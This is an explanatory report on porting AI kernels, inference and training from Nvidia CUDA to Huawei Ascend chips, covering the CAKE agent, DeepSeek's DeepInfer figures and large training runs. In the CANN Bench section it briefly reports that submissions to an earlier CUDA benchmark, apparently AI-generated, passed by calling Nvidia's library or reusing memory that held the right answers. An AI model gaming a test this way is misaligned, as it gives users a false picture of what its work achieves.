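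2. It writes a plain PyTorch version, or keeps one the engineer supplied, to provide the correct answers for testing.
3. A router chooses among four methods of generating code, based on how each has performed on similar operators.
4. The chosen method produces both parts of the operator, the tiling program and the kernel.
5. CAKE builds a CANN package, installs it and creates the Python function that calls it.
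6. It runs the operator on the chip, compares the answers with the PyTorch version and measures the time.

Failures go back to the step that probably caused them. For example, a build error goes back to the fourth step, while wrong numbers may come from an error in the contract, the PyTorch version or the tiling. If the operator is correct but slow, CAKE can run an evolutionary search to improve it.

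The router is less useful on the newest chips. On the Ascend 950, only one method supports ordinary vector and matrix operators, and another handles all the operators with irregular memory access, so the router has no alternative methods to choose from for either type. CAKE also records what it learns from each run in a shared wiki. A separate agent reads the results and proposes changes to CAKE, which people must approve. Pan and colleagues did not measure how much the wiki contributes to the results.

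### What CAKE achieved on 53 operators

Huawei tested CAKE on the Ascend 950PR with its own benchmark, CANN Bench, which shares several authors with CAKE. The benchmark has 53 operators, each with 20 public test cases and 80 hidden ones. At least half of the public cases for each operator use awkward shapes, many with prime dimensions such as 1,009, to expose tiling mistakes. Gao and colleagues forbid submissions from calling Huawei's existing operators, moving work to the CPU, storing answers or interfering with the timing. They set these rules because some submissions to an earlier CUDA benchmark had called Nvidia's library or reused memory that still held the right answer.

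CAKE passed all 1,060 public test cases and 4,167 of the 4,240 hidden ones, and 38 of the 53 operators passed every hidden case. These totals combine the best leaderboard result for each operator, so a single run would probably do somewhat worse. The pass rates are still far higher than those of 2025, but CAKE can test and repair its code many times, while the earlier models had one attempt.

CAKE's average speedup on the 950PR was 1.334 times over a baseline. Gao and colleagues define the benchmark's baseline as Huawei's own version of the operator, called from PyTorch without tuning on the same Ascend chip. They gave this definition for the 910B2, but the 950PR figure presumably uses it too. The figure therefore compares CAKE with Huawei's standard software and does not involve Nvidia chips.

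Each operator also gets a score out of 100, with 20 points for compiling, 30 for correct answers and 50 for speed. If *B* is the baseline time, *H* the theoretical minimum for the hardware and *T* the new kernel's time, the share of the speed points is

(*B* − *H*) / ((*T* − *H*) + (*B* − *H*)).

If the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the hardware limit is 40, a correct kernel that also takes 100 microseconds gets half of the speed points and a total of 75. A correct kernel that takes 75 microseconds, making it 1.33 times as fast, gets 63% of the speed points and a total of about 82. CAKE's overall average was 78.63, but scores depended heavily on difficulty.

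| Level | Operators | Score, public cases | Hidden cases passed | Score, hidden cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: simple vector operators | 8 | 86.86 | 100% | 91.76 |
| 2: combined vector operators | 16 | 82.07 | 99.22% | 80.31 |
| 3: vector and matrix operators | 21 | 76.32 | 98.21% | 76.46 |
| 4: large fused operators, such as sparse attention | 8 | 74.11 | 94.84% | 63.34 |

CAKE's level 4 kernels scored 63 points on the hidden cases, about 48 of them for compiling and giving correct answers. The other 15 or so were for speed, where matching the baseline on every correct case would have earned nearly 24. CAKE's most complex kernels were therefore probably slower than Huawei's own on these cases, and the average speedup must come mainly from simpler operators. Level 4 includes the attention kernels on which laboratories spend the most effort.

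### Twenty rounds on one kernel

AI has a clearer advantage when there is no fast kernel to compete with. For example, the benchmark has no optimised Huawei version of EngramGateFusion, one of the 53 operators, and ordinary PyTorch needs about a hundred small kernels to compute it. The operator, named after DeepSeek's Engram, combines a calculation that carries a value from one step to the next with a convolution, which mixes each position in a sequence with several earlier ones.

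Pan and colleagues ran CAKE's evolutionary search on this operator for 20 rounds, using a 910B2 instead of the 950PR. CAKE's first working kernel took a total of 1,452 microseconds on the 20 test cases, and its best kernel took 776, making it 1.87 times as fast. The final operator was on average 29.5 times as fast as the PyTorch version. The search called a language model 1,037 times and produced 36 variants.

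Some of the improvements were ones a specialist might make. The convolution uses earlier positions that lie a fixed distance apart, so a kernel that works through the sequence in order has to keep all the rows in between. With four inputs spaced three positions apart, for instance, it needs a buffer of 12 rows. CAKE instead processed every third position together, which needs only four rows. In a later round, it multiplied two sets of weights together in advance, which saved a multiplication for every row.

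The kernel still took 12.6 times the theoretical minimum on average, though that minimum assumes perfect overlap between all the units and may be unachievable. When the researchers submitted the operator for official grading on a 910C, it failed 12 of the 20 cases because the tiling program and the kernel used different buffer layouts on that chip. The last round fixed this by having both use the same definition. An operator that passes every test on one Ascend model therefore needs to be tested again on the next, even within the older generation.

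### Starting from CUDA code

A company moving from Nvidia already has working CUDA code, but none of these systems is designed to take it as input. AscendKernelGen, AscendCraft and AgenticCANN start from a description of the operator, AscendOptimizer starts from Ascend C, and CAKE accepts either. The closest thing to a direct test of AI translation is still Huawei's trial of cuda2ascend-simt, which counted any working port as a success, however slowly it ran.

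The missing step may be fairly small. Many CUDA kernels come with a slow PyTorch version for testing, and CAKE could start from that version. If there isn't one, a language model could write it from the CUDA source. Going through PyTorch would have an advantage over direct translation, because it would discard the threads and warps and let the model plan the tiles from scratch. But CUDA code may contain undocumented choices, such as where it rounds or how it handles an empty array. A new PyTorch version could miss these, and every later test would then check the Ascend kernel against the wrong answers.

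Tests of single operators also leave out much of what a company has to move. A training system contains hundreds of operators, plus code that exchanges data between chips, saves progress and recovers from crashes. An operator that passes its own tests with an error within the permitted limit can still cause trouble after thousands of training steps. The first release of CANN Bench also omitted FP8 and 4-bit floating-point formats, although support for FP8 is one of the main reasons to use the Ascend 950.

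### Liang Wenfeng's argument

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, believes that AI coding and TileLang will remove the CUDA barrier. TileLang suits AI coding because its kernels are short and leave the signals between units to the compiler, so a model has fewer chances to make the mistakes that ruin its Ascend C code. AscendCraft's results support this, since its gains came from a language simpler than Ascend C and much like TileLang. The shortage of examples should also ease as Huawei and DeepSeek publish more Ascend code for models to learn from.

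AI speeds up CUDA work too. According to Pan and colleagues, AI agents are approaching expert performance on GPU kernel benchmarks but remain less capable on Ascend. If so, Nvidia's customers currently gain more from AI than Huawei's do, and new model designs may still run well on Nvidia chips first.

This reply is about Nvidia's lead and doesn't answer Liang's claim, which is about how much work it takes to leave CUDA. A company that wants to switch needs Ascend versions of the operators it uses, perhaps a few dozen beyond those in Huawei's library. If AI cuts the work on each from weeks to a day, switching takes much less work, even if CUDA programmers save just as much time on their own new kernels. Liang is probably right about simple and medium-sized operators, but in the published results specialists still do better on the largest attention kernels.

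AI could help most in replacing CUDA's libraries for engineering and scientific simulation. Many of their users would accept a correct kernel that runs at half the possible speed, and AI now writes that kind most reliably. Each library would still need trustworthy tests, and for specialised scientific code, producing them may take longer than writing the kernels.

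## Moving inference to Ascend

A finished model is easier to move than a training run, partly because the list of kernels it needs is fixed and often short. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on a 40-layer model, counts 15 kernels for reading a prompt and 11 for generating a token in one type of layer. Inference also has no backward pass, so it needs no memory for corrections to the weights.

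Much of the remaining software is shared. Inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang also manage the KV cache, which stores attention data for tokens the model has already read so that the model doesn't have to recompute it. The vLLM Ascend add-on lets vLLM run on Huawei's chips, and Huawei supports both vLLM and SGLang alongside MindIE. According to Tan's *Optimizing inference engine for large MoE language models* (2025), JiuSi, an inference engine from Huawei's own laboratory, builds on vLLM.

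### Five steps

When nobody has yet prepared a model for Ascend, the work has roughly five steps:

1. Convert the weights to a number format that the chip supports.
2. Supply kernels for operators that CANN's library lacks.
3. Divide the model among the chips.
4. Compare its outputs with the original's.
5. Tune it for speed.

The first step, converting the model's weights, takes the most work on older Ascend chips, which don't support the 8-bit format FP8. DeepSeek published R1, its 2025 reasoning model, with 671 billion weights in FP8. BestHub's *Deploying DeepSeek R1 on Huawei Ascend 910B* describes converting them to 16 bits, which brings the total to about 1.4 terabytes and requires 32 cards in two machines. The conversion script has to run on hardware that supports FP8, so the team also needs access to another kind of chip. The Ascend 950 supports FP8 and a 4-bit format, which removes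 most of this work for recent models.

Dividing a model among many chips can also make up for weaker chips. Tan, who directs a software laboratory at Huawei, compared Nvidia's 72-GPU NVL72 with Huawei's CloudMatrix384, a 2025 system with 384 older Ascend chips. The Huawei system had 300 petaflops of computing power, compared with 180 for Nvidia's, and about twice the total memory bandwidth. Each Ascend chip, however, had less than a third of the computing power of an Nvidia GPU. Serving a model this way depends heavily on the links between chips and on the software that manages them.

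A few sample questions are not enough to compare outputs. An older vLLM Ascend *Release note* lists fixes for two accuracy faults. One affected models divided among several chips, and the other affected DeepSeek's V3 and R1 on long sequences in one of the graph modes. A short test on a single chip would probably have missed both.

Tuning often includes speculative decoding, which can produce several tokens in each pass through a model instead of the usual one. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass and keeps those consistent with its own predictions. Decoding is therefore faster when the text is more predictable. According to Shan and colleagues, Huawei publishes the time per pass in its benchmarks and leaves users to calculate their speed from the number of tokens their own text yields per pass. If a pass takes 20 milliseconds, 2.5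 tokens per pass gives 125 tokens per second, and two gives 100.

### From V3.2-Exp to V4

Only CUDA could run DeepSeek's V3 and R1 properly on the day each was released, according to Shan and colleagues. V3.2-Exp followed in September 2025 with a new sparse attention method, which needed new kernels on every chip. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei's team and the vLLM Ascend community responded quickly. The community published instructions for installing the extra operators, and the CANN team published a recipe for running the model. The Chinese chip makers Cambricon and Hygon also announced support.

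For V4, the two companies did more of the work before the April 2026 launch. DeepSeek tested a new way of running the model's experts on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The method splits the experts into small groups, or waves. While one wave computes, the system sends tokens for the next and returns results from the previous one.

This made general inference 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as a strong version without the overlap, and up to 1.96 times as fast for work where delay matters most. DeepSeek gives one range for both makers' chips, so the gain on Ascend alone is unknown. It initially published only the CUDA version of the kernel. It released its Ascend libraries in September, in the component release that Shan and Patel describe.

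The report also calculates how fast the links between chips must be. If each token is an array of *h* numbers and each expert works internally with arrays of *d* numbers, processing one token in one expert takes 6*hd* operations and 3*h* bytes of traffic, with one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back. The ratio is 2*d*, or 6,144 operations per byte for V4 Pro. The computation can hide the traffic completely if the chip's peak speed divided by its link bandwidth is no higher than this ratio.

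Slower chips meet this condition more easily. At the Ascend 950DT's rated FP8 speed of 804 trillion operations per second, links of about 131 gigabytes per second are enough. Nvidia's B200, rated at 4,500 trillion, needs about 732. The design therefore suits chips with modest computing power from any maker.

Huawei prepared the kernels and published an optimisation guide with benchmark figures on the day DeepSeek's V4 came out. Shan and colleagues report that CANN and CUDA were the only software platforms that ran V4 well that day. They also report that DeepSeek served part of its V4 traffic on Huawei chips from the start.

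Support in the standard open-source software may have taken longer. vLLM Ascend's *Release Notes* (2026) announce full support for V4 on the Ascend 950 in a test release dated 16 June, more than seven weeks after the model came out. DeepSeek and Huawei could launch with software they had prepared together, but companies that relied on vLLM might have had to wait for a stable version.

DeepSeek said that a shortage of high-end computing power limited its V4 Pro service and that it expected to cut the price sharply once Ascend 950 supernodes arrived in large numbers, according to 电脑商情在线's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026). TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026) reported that, as of June, Huawei planned to bring the 950DT to its cloud service in August instead of the fourth quarter.

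### DeepInfer and its live measurements

DeepInfer is the inference engine behind DeepSeek's own services. DeepSeek first released it on 20 October 2026, with support for Nvidia and Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). On 1 December, DeepSeek added the code it uses in production on Ascend and published measurements of the chip serving paying customers. Such measurements are rarely published for Chinese chips.

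The model was V4.1 Flash, and DeepSeek's announcement lists the machine as a "950DT-PC16 UBL128", a supernode of 128 cards. DeepSeek's own figures cover live traffic from 16:00 to 18:00 that day. The company also published results for an unnamed competitor's hardware. 赵 thinks this was probably Nvidia's B200 or GB200, because both use the Nvidia architecture that DeepInfer lists as its only alternative to the Ascend 950.

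The table combines figures from HardverFokusz.hu's *Nyílt forráskódú lett a DeepSeek DeepInfer kódja* (2026) and 中华网's *华为昇腾概念股14股涨停 开源代码推动市场反应* (2026).

| Measurement | Ascend 950DT | Competitor | Competitor's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to first token | 277 ms | 205 ms | 1.4 times |
| Output speed per stream | 138 tokens/s | 239 tokens/s | 1.7 times |
| New prompt tokens read per card | 26,030/s | 77,740/s | 3.0 times |
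| Output tokens per card | 7,409/s | 17,840/s | 2.4 times |
| Revenue per card-hour | 117.9 yuan | 318.1 yuan | 2.7 times |

The service on Ascend is fast enough for users. A stream, meaning one answer in progress, runs at 138 tokens per second, far above reading speed, and 赵 reports that nine out of ten requests received their first token within 459 milliseconds.

The requests were unusual, though, in that they averaged 98,440 tokens, about the length of a book, and 97.2% of those tokens were already in the cache, according to 凤凰网. This is typical of AI agents, which resend their whole history with every step. The chips had to process only about 2,760 new tokens per request, which takes about 0.1 seconds of one card's time, compared with 3.8 seconds for all 98,440.

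DeepSeek designed V4.1 Flash for this kind of work. The model stores 890 bytes of long-range attention data per token, about a quarter of what V4 Flash needs, so an average request takes up about 88 megabytes. It uses 8 billion of its 552 billion main weights for each input token and 16 billion for each output token. The good result on Ascend is therefore partly due to the model, and a different model could do much worse on the same chips.

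### Why revenue and speed differ

The competitor's hardware delivers an answer to each user 1.7 times as fast. Its revenue per card, which depends on all the work a card does in an hour, is 2.7 times as high.

An Ascend card handles roughly 54 answers at once and the competitor's card 75, estimated by dividing each card's total output by the speed of one stream. The estimate is imprecise because the output figures are for full load, while the speeds come from live traffic. The competitor's card generates each answer 1.7 times as fast and handles about 1.4 times as many, so its total output is 2.4 times as high. DeepSeek also charges for processing prompts, where the competitor's card has a threefold lead, so the revenue ratio of 2.7 falls between the two.

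The revenue is a calculated figure, not DeepSeek's recorded income. It assumes that the cards are 80% busy and that every customer pays the off-peak price. In *DeepSeek：昇腾每小时118元*, the columnist 大G看科技 (2026) gives that price as 1 yuan per million new input tokens and 0.02 yuan per million cached ones. But the two hours were in DeepSeek's peak period, when prices are twice as high, so the same work would have brought in about 236 yuan per card-hour.

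At full load, an Ascend card that only read prompts would earn 93.7 yuan an hour from new tokens and 65.1 from cached ones. 大G看科技 concludes that new input brings in 59% of DeepSeek's revenue, but this leaves out what customers pay for output. Without any repeated text, the card would earn 41% less for the same amount of arithmetic.

### The gap grows with the number of users

DeepSeek also published charts of output speed at different loads. *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, an article by a contributor to 钛媒体, gives values read off those charts. Both tests spread the experts over 64 cards and used about 130,000 tokens of context per request.

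| Streams per card | Ascend 950DT, tokens/s per card | B200, tokens/s per card | Ascend as a share of B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

With eight streams, neither chip has enough work to fill its arithmetic units. Fixed overhead, such as starting kernels and exchanging data, probably takes up much of each pass, and good software can reduce it on either chip. Each additional stream adds arithmetic and cached data to read. The B200 has over five times the Ascend card's rated FP8 speed and twice its memory bandwidth, so its throughput can keep rising with more streams long after the Ascend card's has levelled off.

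News reports have picked figures from different ends of this range. 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) highlights a low-load speed of 332 tokens per second for a single stream, 94% of the competitor's. That result is real, but a service with DeepSeek's traffic would need far too many cards if each ran only eight streams. The live speed of 138 tokens per second suggests that each card runs closer to 64.

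In the charts, Ascend reads prompts at about 37% of the B200's speed at every batch size, twice the ratio of their rated FP8 speeds. The B200 was probably not using all of its computing power, so specification sheets make Ascend look worse than it is for this job. However, HardverFokusz.hu reports that Liang Wenfeng told investors in November that Huawei's technology was about two years behind.

### How cheap an Ascend card-hour has to be

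An Ascend card earns 37.1% as much as the competitor's card (117.9 / 318.1). For the same return on each yuan spent, its hourly cost, including the purchase price, electricity, space, networking and maintenance, must be no more than 37.1% of the competitor's. If the competitor's card costs 60 yuan an hour, for example, the Ascend card must cost 22 yuan or less. The operator also needs 2.7 Ascend cards to replace each of the competitor's, and the extra racks and power count towards the cost.

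DeepSeek has not published its costs. 中财网's later summary of broker research gives monthly rents of 90,000 yuan for a 950DT machine and 335,000 yuan for a B200 machine. The Ascend rent is 27% of the B200 rent, which is well below the limit if both machines have the same number of cards. With eight cards in each machine, each card would cost about 16 yuan an hour on Ascend and 58 on the B200, and revenue per yuan of rent would be 7.5 yuan on Ascend and 5.5 on the B200. These rents are weak evidence, though, because the summary does not give the number of cards and describes the 118 yuan of revenue as a cost.

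The 37.1% limit also applies only to DeepSeek's mix of work. If both systems are equally busy, changes in price or load don't affect the limit, but changes in the kind of request do. It falls towards 33%, the ratio of the two cards' reading speeds, for a service whose customers mostly pay for new prompt text, and rises towards 42% for one that mostly generates long answers. A premium service with only a few streams per card could pay almost as much for an Ascend card as for a B200 and do equally well.

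Many Chinese companies cannot freely choose between B200s and Ascend cards. If a firm cannot get B200s, its Ascend cards only need to earn more than they cost, which is a much easier test. At the rents above, they would do so even if they were busy only a quarter of the time, not counting staff and other expenses.

### What other companies can reuse

DeepInfer's code is free for commercial use under the Apache 2.0 licence, as TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) notes. It includes the scheduler, which prepares the next batch on the CPU while the chip processes the current one. The public version lacks one piece of hand-tuned attention code, which makes it up to 5% slower overall than the version DeepSeek runs, according to 钛媒体.

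The larger omissions are outside the kernels. *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026) lists three: the KV cache system, the separation of reading and generating onto different cards, and load balancing between copies of the model. DeepSeek withheld parts of these because they are tied to its internal infrastructure. In the published results, the cache spared the chips 97% of the reading, so a company that installs DeepInfer gets fast kernels but has to build or find a comparable cache before it can expect similar revenue.

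The code also requires CANN 9.3, a newer version than DeepSeek's own TileKernels library needs. It runs on the Ascend 950 but not on the 910B or 910C, so companies with older chips still depend on vLLM Ascend, MindIE or their own engineers. For most of them vLLM Ascend is probably the better choice anyway, because it supports many models and does not require a team that can maintain an inference engine. DeepInfer will be more useful to cloud providers that serve V4.1 Flash on a large scale, and to the developers of vLLM and SGLang, who can copy its methods.

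## Moving training to Ascend and what it costs

In 2025, DeepSeek tried to train R2, its planned next model, on Ascend after the authorities reportedly persuaded it to use Huawei's chips. It could not complete a single successful run, even with Huawei's engineers on site to help, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia GPUs for training and kept Ascend for inference.

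This account comes only from the Financial Times, and DeepSeek has not described what went wrong. The reported causes were unstable performance, slow links between chips and gaps in CANN. Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply* suggests that DeepSeek may also have run out of time, because all its software was written for CUDA and it may have begun working with CANN only that spring. It is also unclear whether DeepSeek used Huawei's 384-chip supernode, whose fast links might have solved the problem of slow connections between chips.

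Yet in May 2025, about three months before DeepSeek's failure became public, Huawei reported training a 718-billion-parameter model on roughly 6,000 Ascend chips. Ascend could evidently support a large training run, but Huawei had written the software itself and designed the model around the chip, two advantages that DeepSeek lacked.

### What training adds

Training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as running inference on the same text, because the backward pass takes about twice as much as the forward pass. It also needs kernels that inference never uses. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *TeleChat to Xing4* how China Telecom trained its Xing 4 models on Ascend. They timed 150 kernels in the forward pass of one layer, which took 115 milliseconds in total. The longest-running kernel took a third of that time and is used only to train the small network that picks out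 which earlier tokens matter. A company that had already moved this model's inference to Ascend would still lack that kernel.

Memory is another difficulty. The backward pass needs many of the intermediate results of the forward pass, and in the 285-billion-parameter Xing 4 one array used by the attention step takes up 512 MiB per layer, or 22.5 GiB if kept for all 45 layers. The usual solution is to discard such results and recompute them when they are needed. Hu and colleagues measured how much memory this saves and how much extra time it takes for each kernel. The last column below divides the time by the memory.

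| Kernel | Time to repeat it | Memory to keep its output | Time saved per MiB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking out earlier tokens | 21.5 ms | 48 MiB | 0.45 ms |
| Training the network that picks them | 38.3 ms | 193 MiB | 0.20 ms |
| Matrix multiplication, then adding up across chips | 6.0 ms | 64 MiB | 0.09 ms |
| Sparse attention | 13.5 ms | 516 MiB | 0.03 ms |
| Collecting data from other chips, then matrix multiplication | 15.9 ms | 656 MiB | 0.02 ms |

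With 250 MiB to spare in each layer, it is best to keep the first two outputs on this list, which avoids repeating 60 of the 115 milliseconds of work. On the real system, choosing what to keep in this way cut a training step from 28.9 seconds to 26.9.

The optimizer, which turns the calculated errors into new weights, is also used only in training. Xing 4 uses the Muon optimizer, which has to process each weight matrix as a whole, although each chip holds only a slice. In a simple version, all the chips that share a matrix assemble it and repeat the same calculation. China Telecom instead had one chip do the calculation for each matrix and send the slices back. This cut the time per training step from 31.8 seconds to 28.9.

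### Thousands of chips in step

At the end of each training step, the chips combine their results before any of them can go on, so one slow chip delays the whole cluster. If each chip had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a short delay in any step, about 5% of steps would be late with 512 chips and 56% with 8,192.

China Telecom found a similar pattern when it reserved processor cores on the host computers for training, so that logging and other background programs could not interrupt it. This raised throughput by 1% to 2% on 512 Ascend chips and by 5% to 10% on 8,192. A company that tests its software on a few hundred chips may therefore miss problems that slow training substantially at full scale.

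How the model is divided among the chips matters even more. One common method, pipeline parallelism, gives each group of chips a few layers and passes batches of text from group to group. The later groups are idle until the first batch reaches them, and the earlier groups are idle at the end. With *p* groups and *m* batches, each group is idle for (*p* − 1) / (*m* + *p* − 1) of the time, or 27% for four groups and eight batches.

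China Telecom avoided this idle time by keeping a full copy of the weights in every supernode, split across its chips. The heavy traffic then stays on the fast links inside a supernode, and only the combined corrections travel between supernodes. In a test on 1,024 chips with texts of 262,144 tokens, the change cut the step time from 36.4 seconds to 31.8. Together with the Muon change and releasing memory earlier in the backward pass, it brought the step time down to 24.5 seconds, so the same chips did almost one and a half times as much work in the same time.

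None of these changes altered what the model learns from its data. They depend on details of Huawei's supernodes, so a team switching from Nvidia would have had to work them out or get them from someone else.

### Exact results and broken hardware

Numerical errors matter more in training than in a chatbot's replies, where a rounding difference that slightly changes a word does little harm. Each training step starts from the weights that the last one produced, so a fault can affect every later step. The most troublesome faults are silent ones, in which a damaged chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error.

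With ordinary kernels, the order of additions can vary between runs, so engineers cannot tell whether a difference in results comes from a damaged chip or harmless rounding. Meituan, the Chinese food-delivery company, dealt with this in an earlier model by making its calculations deterministic, according to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025). The same step on the same data then always gives identical bits, so any difference between two runs must come from a fault.

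Engineers have to write deterministic kernels for each kind of chip, and these kernels are often slower than ordinary ones. According to Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), which summarises Meituan's account, the company used kernels for its later model, LongCat-2.0, that add numbers in a fixed order, first in pairs and then in pairs of sums. Meituan also built software that detects flipped bits, finds faulty links, routes traffic around them and returns repaired links to service after a stress test.

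Crashes are easier to notice but waste a lot of chip time. If a cluster of 50,000 chips saves its state once an hour, each crash destroys half an hour of work on average, or 25,000 chip-hours, plus the time to restart. Meituan reported cutting failures by more than 70%.

Laboratories have also built their own tools around CUDA to prepare data, monitor training runs, find slow kernels and compare experiments. ChinaTechNews's *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026) compares the move to rebuilding part of a factory. Lists of supported operators rarely include these in-house tools, so a team that plans its migration from such a list will probably underestimate the work.

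### Pretraining runs on Chinese chips

Huawei, Meituan and China Telecom have each described a large pretraining run on Chinese chips. The table combines figures from Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (Pangu Team, 2025), Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* and its launch post, and Hu and colleagues.

| Model | Published | Weights | Chips | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE (Huawei) | May 2025 | 718 billion | About 6,000 Ascend | 30.0% of peak, up from 18.9% |
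| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan) | June 2026 | 1.6 trillion | More than 50,000, maker not named | Over 35% more throughput than a simple version |
| Xing 4 (China Telecom) | November 2026 | 285 billion | 8,192 Ascend 910C | Step time cut from 36.4 to 24.5 seconds in tests on 1,024 chips |

Huawei's figure is model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of the chips' theoretical arithmetic speed that goes into calculations the model needs. Time spent waiting, moving data or repeating discarded work lowers it. The earlier setup processed 0.61 million tokens per second on about 4,000 chips, and the final one processed 1.46 million on about 6,000, so throughput per chip rose from roughly 150 tokens per second to 240. At the final speed, training on 10 trillion tokens would take 79 days. The same 6,000 chips would need about 126 days at the earlier speed per chip.

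The Pangu Team traced the losses to communication, memory and uneven work among the model's experts. It separated the traffic between servers from the faster traffic within them, and ran much of both at the same time as computation. It moved some intermediate results to the host's memory and brought them back just before the backward pass. The software also predicted which experts would be busy and moved them between chips to even out the load.

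Huawei also fitted the model to the hardware by simulating about 10,000 possible designs on the Ascend 910B. It chose one with 61 layers, which in the simulation had almost 15% more training throughput than an otherwise identical design with 66. China Telecom similarly chose 45 wide layers for the 910C. This gave about 10% more training throughput than 60 narrower layers, because wide layers use more of the matrix unit's capacity.

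A company that moves an existing model from Nvidia gets this gain only if it redesigns the model, and then it has to repeat the experiments that showed the old design worked. China Telecom had already developed earlier models in the same family on Ascend and MindSpore, so Xing 4 shows that Ascend can pretrain a large model but is weak evidence of what leaving CUDA costs.

### Whose chips trained LongCat-2.0

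LongCat-2.0 is the most important of these runs because Meituan doesn't sell chips and trained at a much larger scale. Pretraining covered more than 35 trillion tokens and took millions of accelerator-days, and Meituan says it never had to return to an earlier saved state. The figures are consistent, since 50,000 chips running for 40 days is two million accelerator-days. In Meituan's own tests, the model scored 59.5% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, compared with 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

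Meituan has not named the chip maker. Its model card mentions only "AI ASIC superpods" (an ASIC is a chip designed for a particular kind of work). The Reuters report *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*, published in The Standard, quotes a Chinese statement in which the company called the cluster domestic. Nugraha (2026), in *LongCat 2.0*, found that the launch post does not call the chips Chinese.

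Many outsiders think Meituan's chips were Ascend 910Cs. According to TechRadar, Meituan used HCCL, Huawei's library for communication between Ascend chips. xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, adds that the network speed and the 64 GB of memory on each die (one of the two pieces of silicon in a 910C) also match. Tabbit reports that the supernodes have up to 48 machines. With eight chips each, 48 machines would have 384 chips, the same number as Huawei's 910C supernode. The chips were therefore very likely 910Cs, though neither Meituan nor Huawei has confirmed it.

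Whoever made the chips, Meituan said in the launch post, as Nugraha quotes it, that the software community around them was less developed than Nvidia's and that each device had much less memory than an Nvidia H800. The throughput gain of more than 35% came from Meituan's own engineering, which a smaller company might not be able to afford.

### Post-training DeepSeek's V4 Pro

In June 2026, Huawei, two research institutes in Shenzhen and the Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus announced that they had post-trained V4 Pro, DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. DeepSeek, which had already pretrained and released the model, was not part of the group. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported the announcement in the South China Morning Post, based on information from Shenzhen's city government.

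The group updated every weight, whereas many companies adapt a large model by training only a small added layer. Updating every weight takes far more memory than serving the model. With Adam, a widely used optimizer, each weight needs about 16 bytes: two for the weight itself, two for its correction and 12 for the optimizer's more precise records. For 1.6 trillion weights, that comes to 25.6 terabytes, the entire memory of 200 Ascend 910C chips, not counting intermediate results. Serving the model at one byte per weight would take 1.6 terabytes, which fits on 13 chips.

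The group ran a demanding training job on Ascend, but Tom's Hardware points out that the announcement included no benchmark results, running time, efficiency figure or comparison with Nvidia. Without these, people outside the group cannot judge whether the job was practical.

Post-training is also much smaller than pretraining. DeepSeek pretrained V4 Pro on more than 32 trillion tokens, and most of the model's training reportedly took place on Nvidia chips. A failed post-training run can restart from the finished pretrained model, so a failure wastes less computing time.

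Reinforcement learning can also reuse much of the inference software, because the model has to generate answers before the training software can adjust the weights. In China Telecom's system, one set of chips generates the answers while another updates the model. A company with a good inference engine on Ascend already has most of the software the first set needs. Pretraining doesn't involve generating answers, so it benefits much less from the inference software of the past two years.

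### Forty models and the leading laboratories

In September 2026 Huawei said developers had trained more than 40 models natively on Ascend and CANN, and that Ascend was the only Chinese platform to support pretraining, according to 财经网. A month earlier the South China Morning Post had reported that developers were still training China's most advanced models on Nvidia chips. *China's top AI is still trained on Nvidia chips*, a summary by a Mexican university's Observatorio Global UDLAP, gives the cost of changing software as the main reason.

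Both statements can be true. Huawei counts a model with a few billion weights the same as one with a trillion, and it did not define native training, so some of the 40 may have used Ascend only for post-training. The total presumably also includes Huawei's own Pangu models and those of partners such as China Telecom. The newspaper wrote about a handful of leading laboratories, and it cited LongCat-2.0 as a sign that some Chinese teams had begun to train fully on local chips.

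The leading laboratories are the better evidence of whether software still holds customers back, because they have the most engineers and the strongest reasons to secure chips that the US government cannot cut off. If even they prefer to train on Nvidia when they can, the remaining software problems must be considerable, although part of the reason is that Ascend chips are slower and in short supply.

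### Estimates of the cost

In 2025, the Financial Times gave an estimate of about three months of disruption. The South China Morning Post published more detailed estimates in August 2026. One researcher told the newspaper that moving an established operation to Ascend could add at least 50% to a project's time and expense. ChinaTechNews reports that an open model such as DeepSeek's might need only a few developers and several additional weeks, while a difficult closed model could take about ten engineers more than half a year. Observatorio Global UDLAP puts the extra time at about a month for the open model and more than six months for Kimi K3, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI.

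The newspaper gave no exact number for "a few developers", so the table assumes three.

| Model | Engineers | Extra time | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, such as DeepSeek's | 3 (assumed) | About 1 month | About 3 engineer-months |
| Closed, such as Kimi K3 | About 10 | More than 6 months | More than 60 engineer-months |

By this estimate, the closed model takes at least 20 times as much work. The ratio would be 30 with two developers on the open model and 12 with five.

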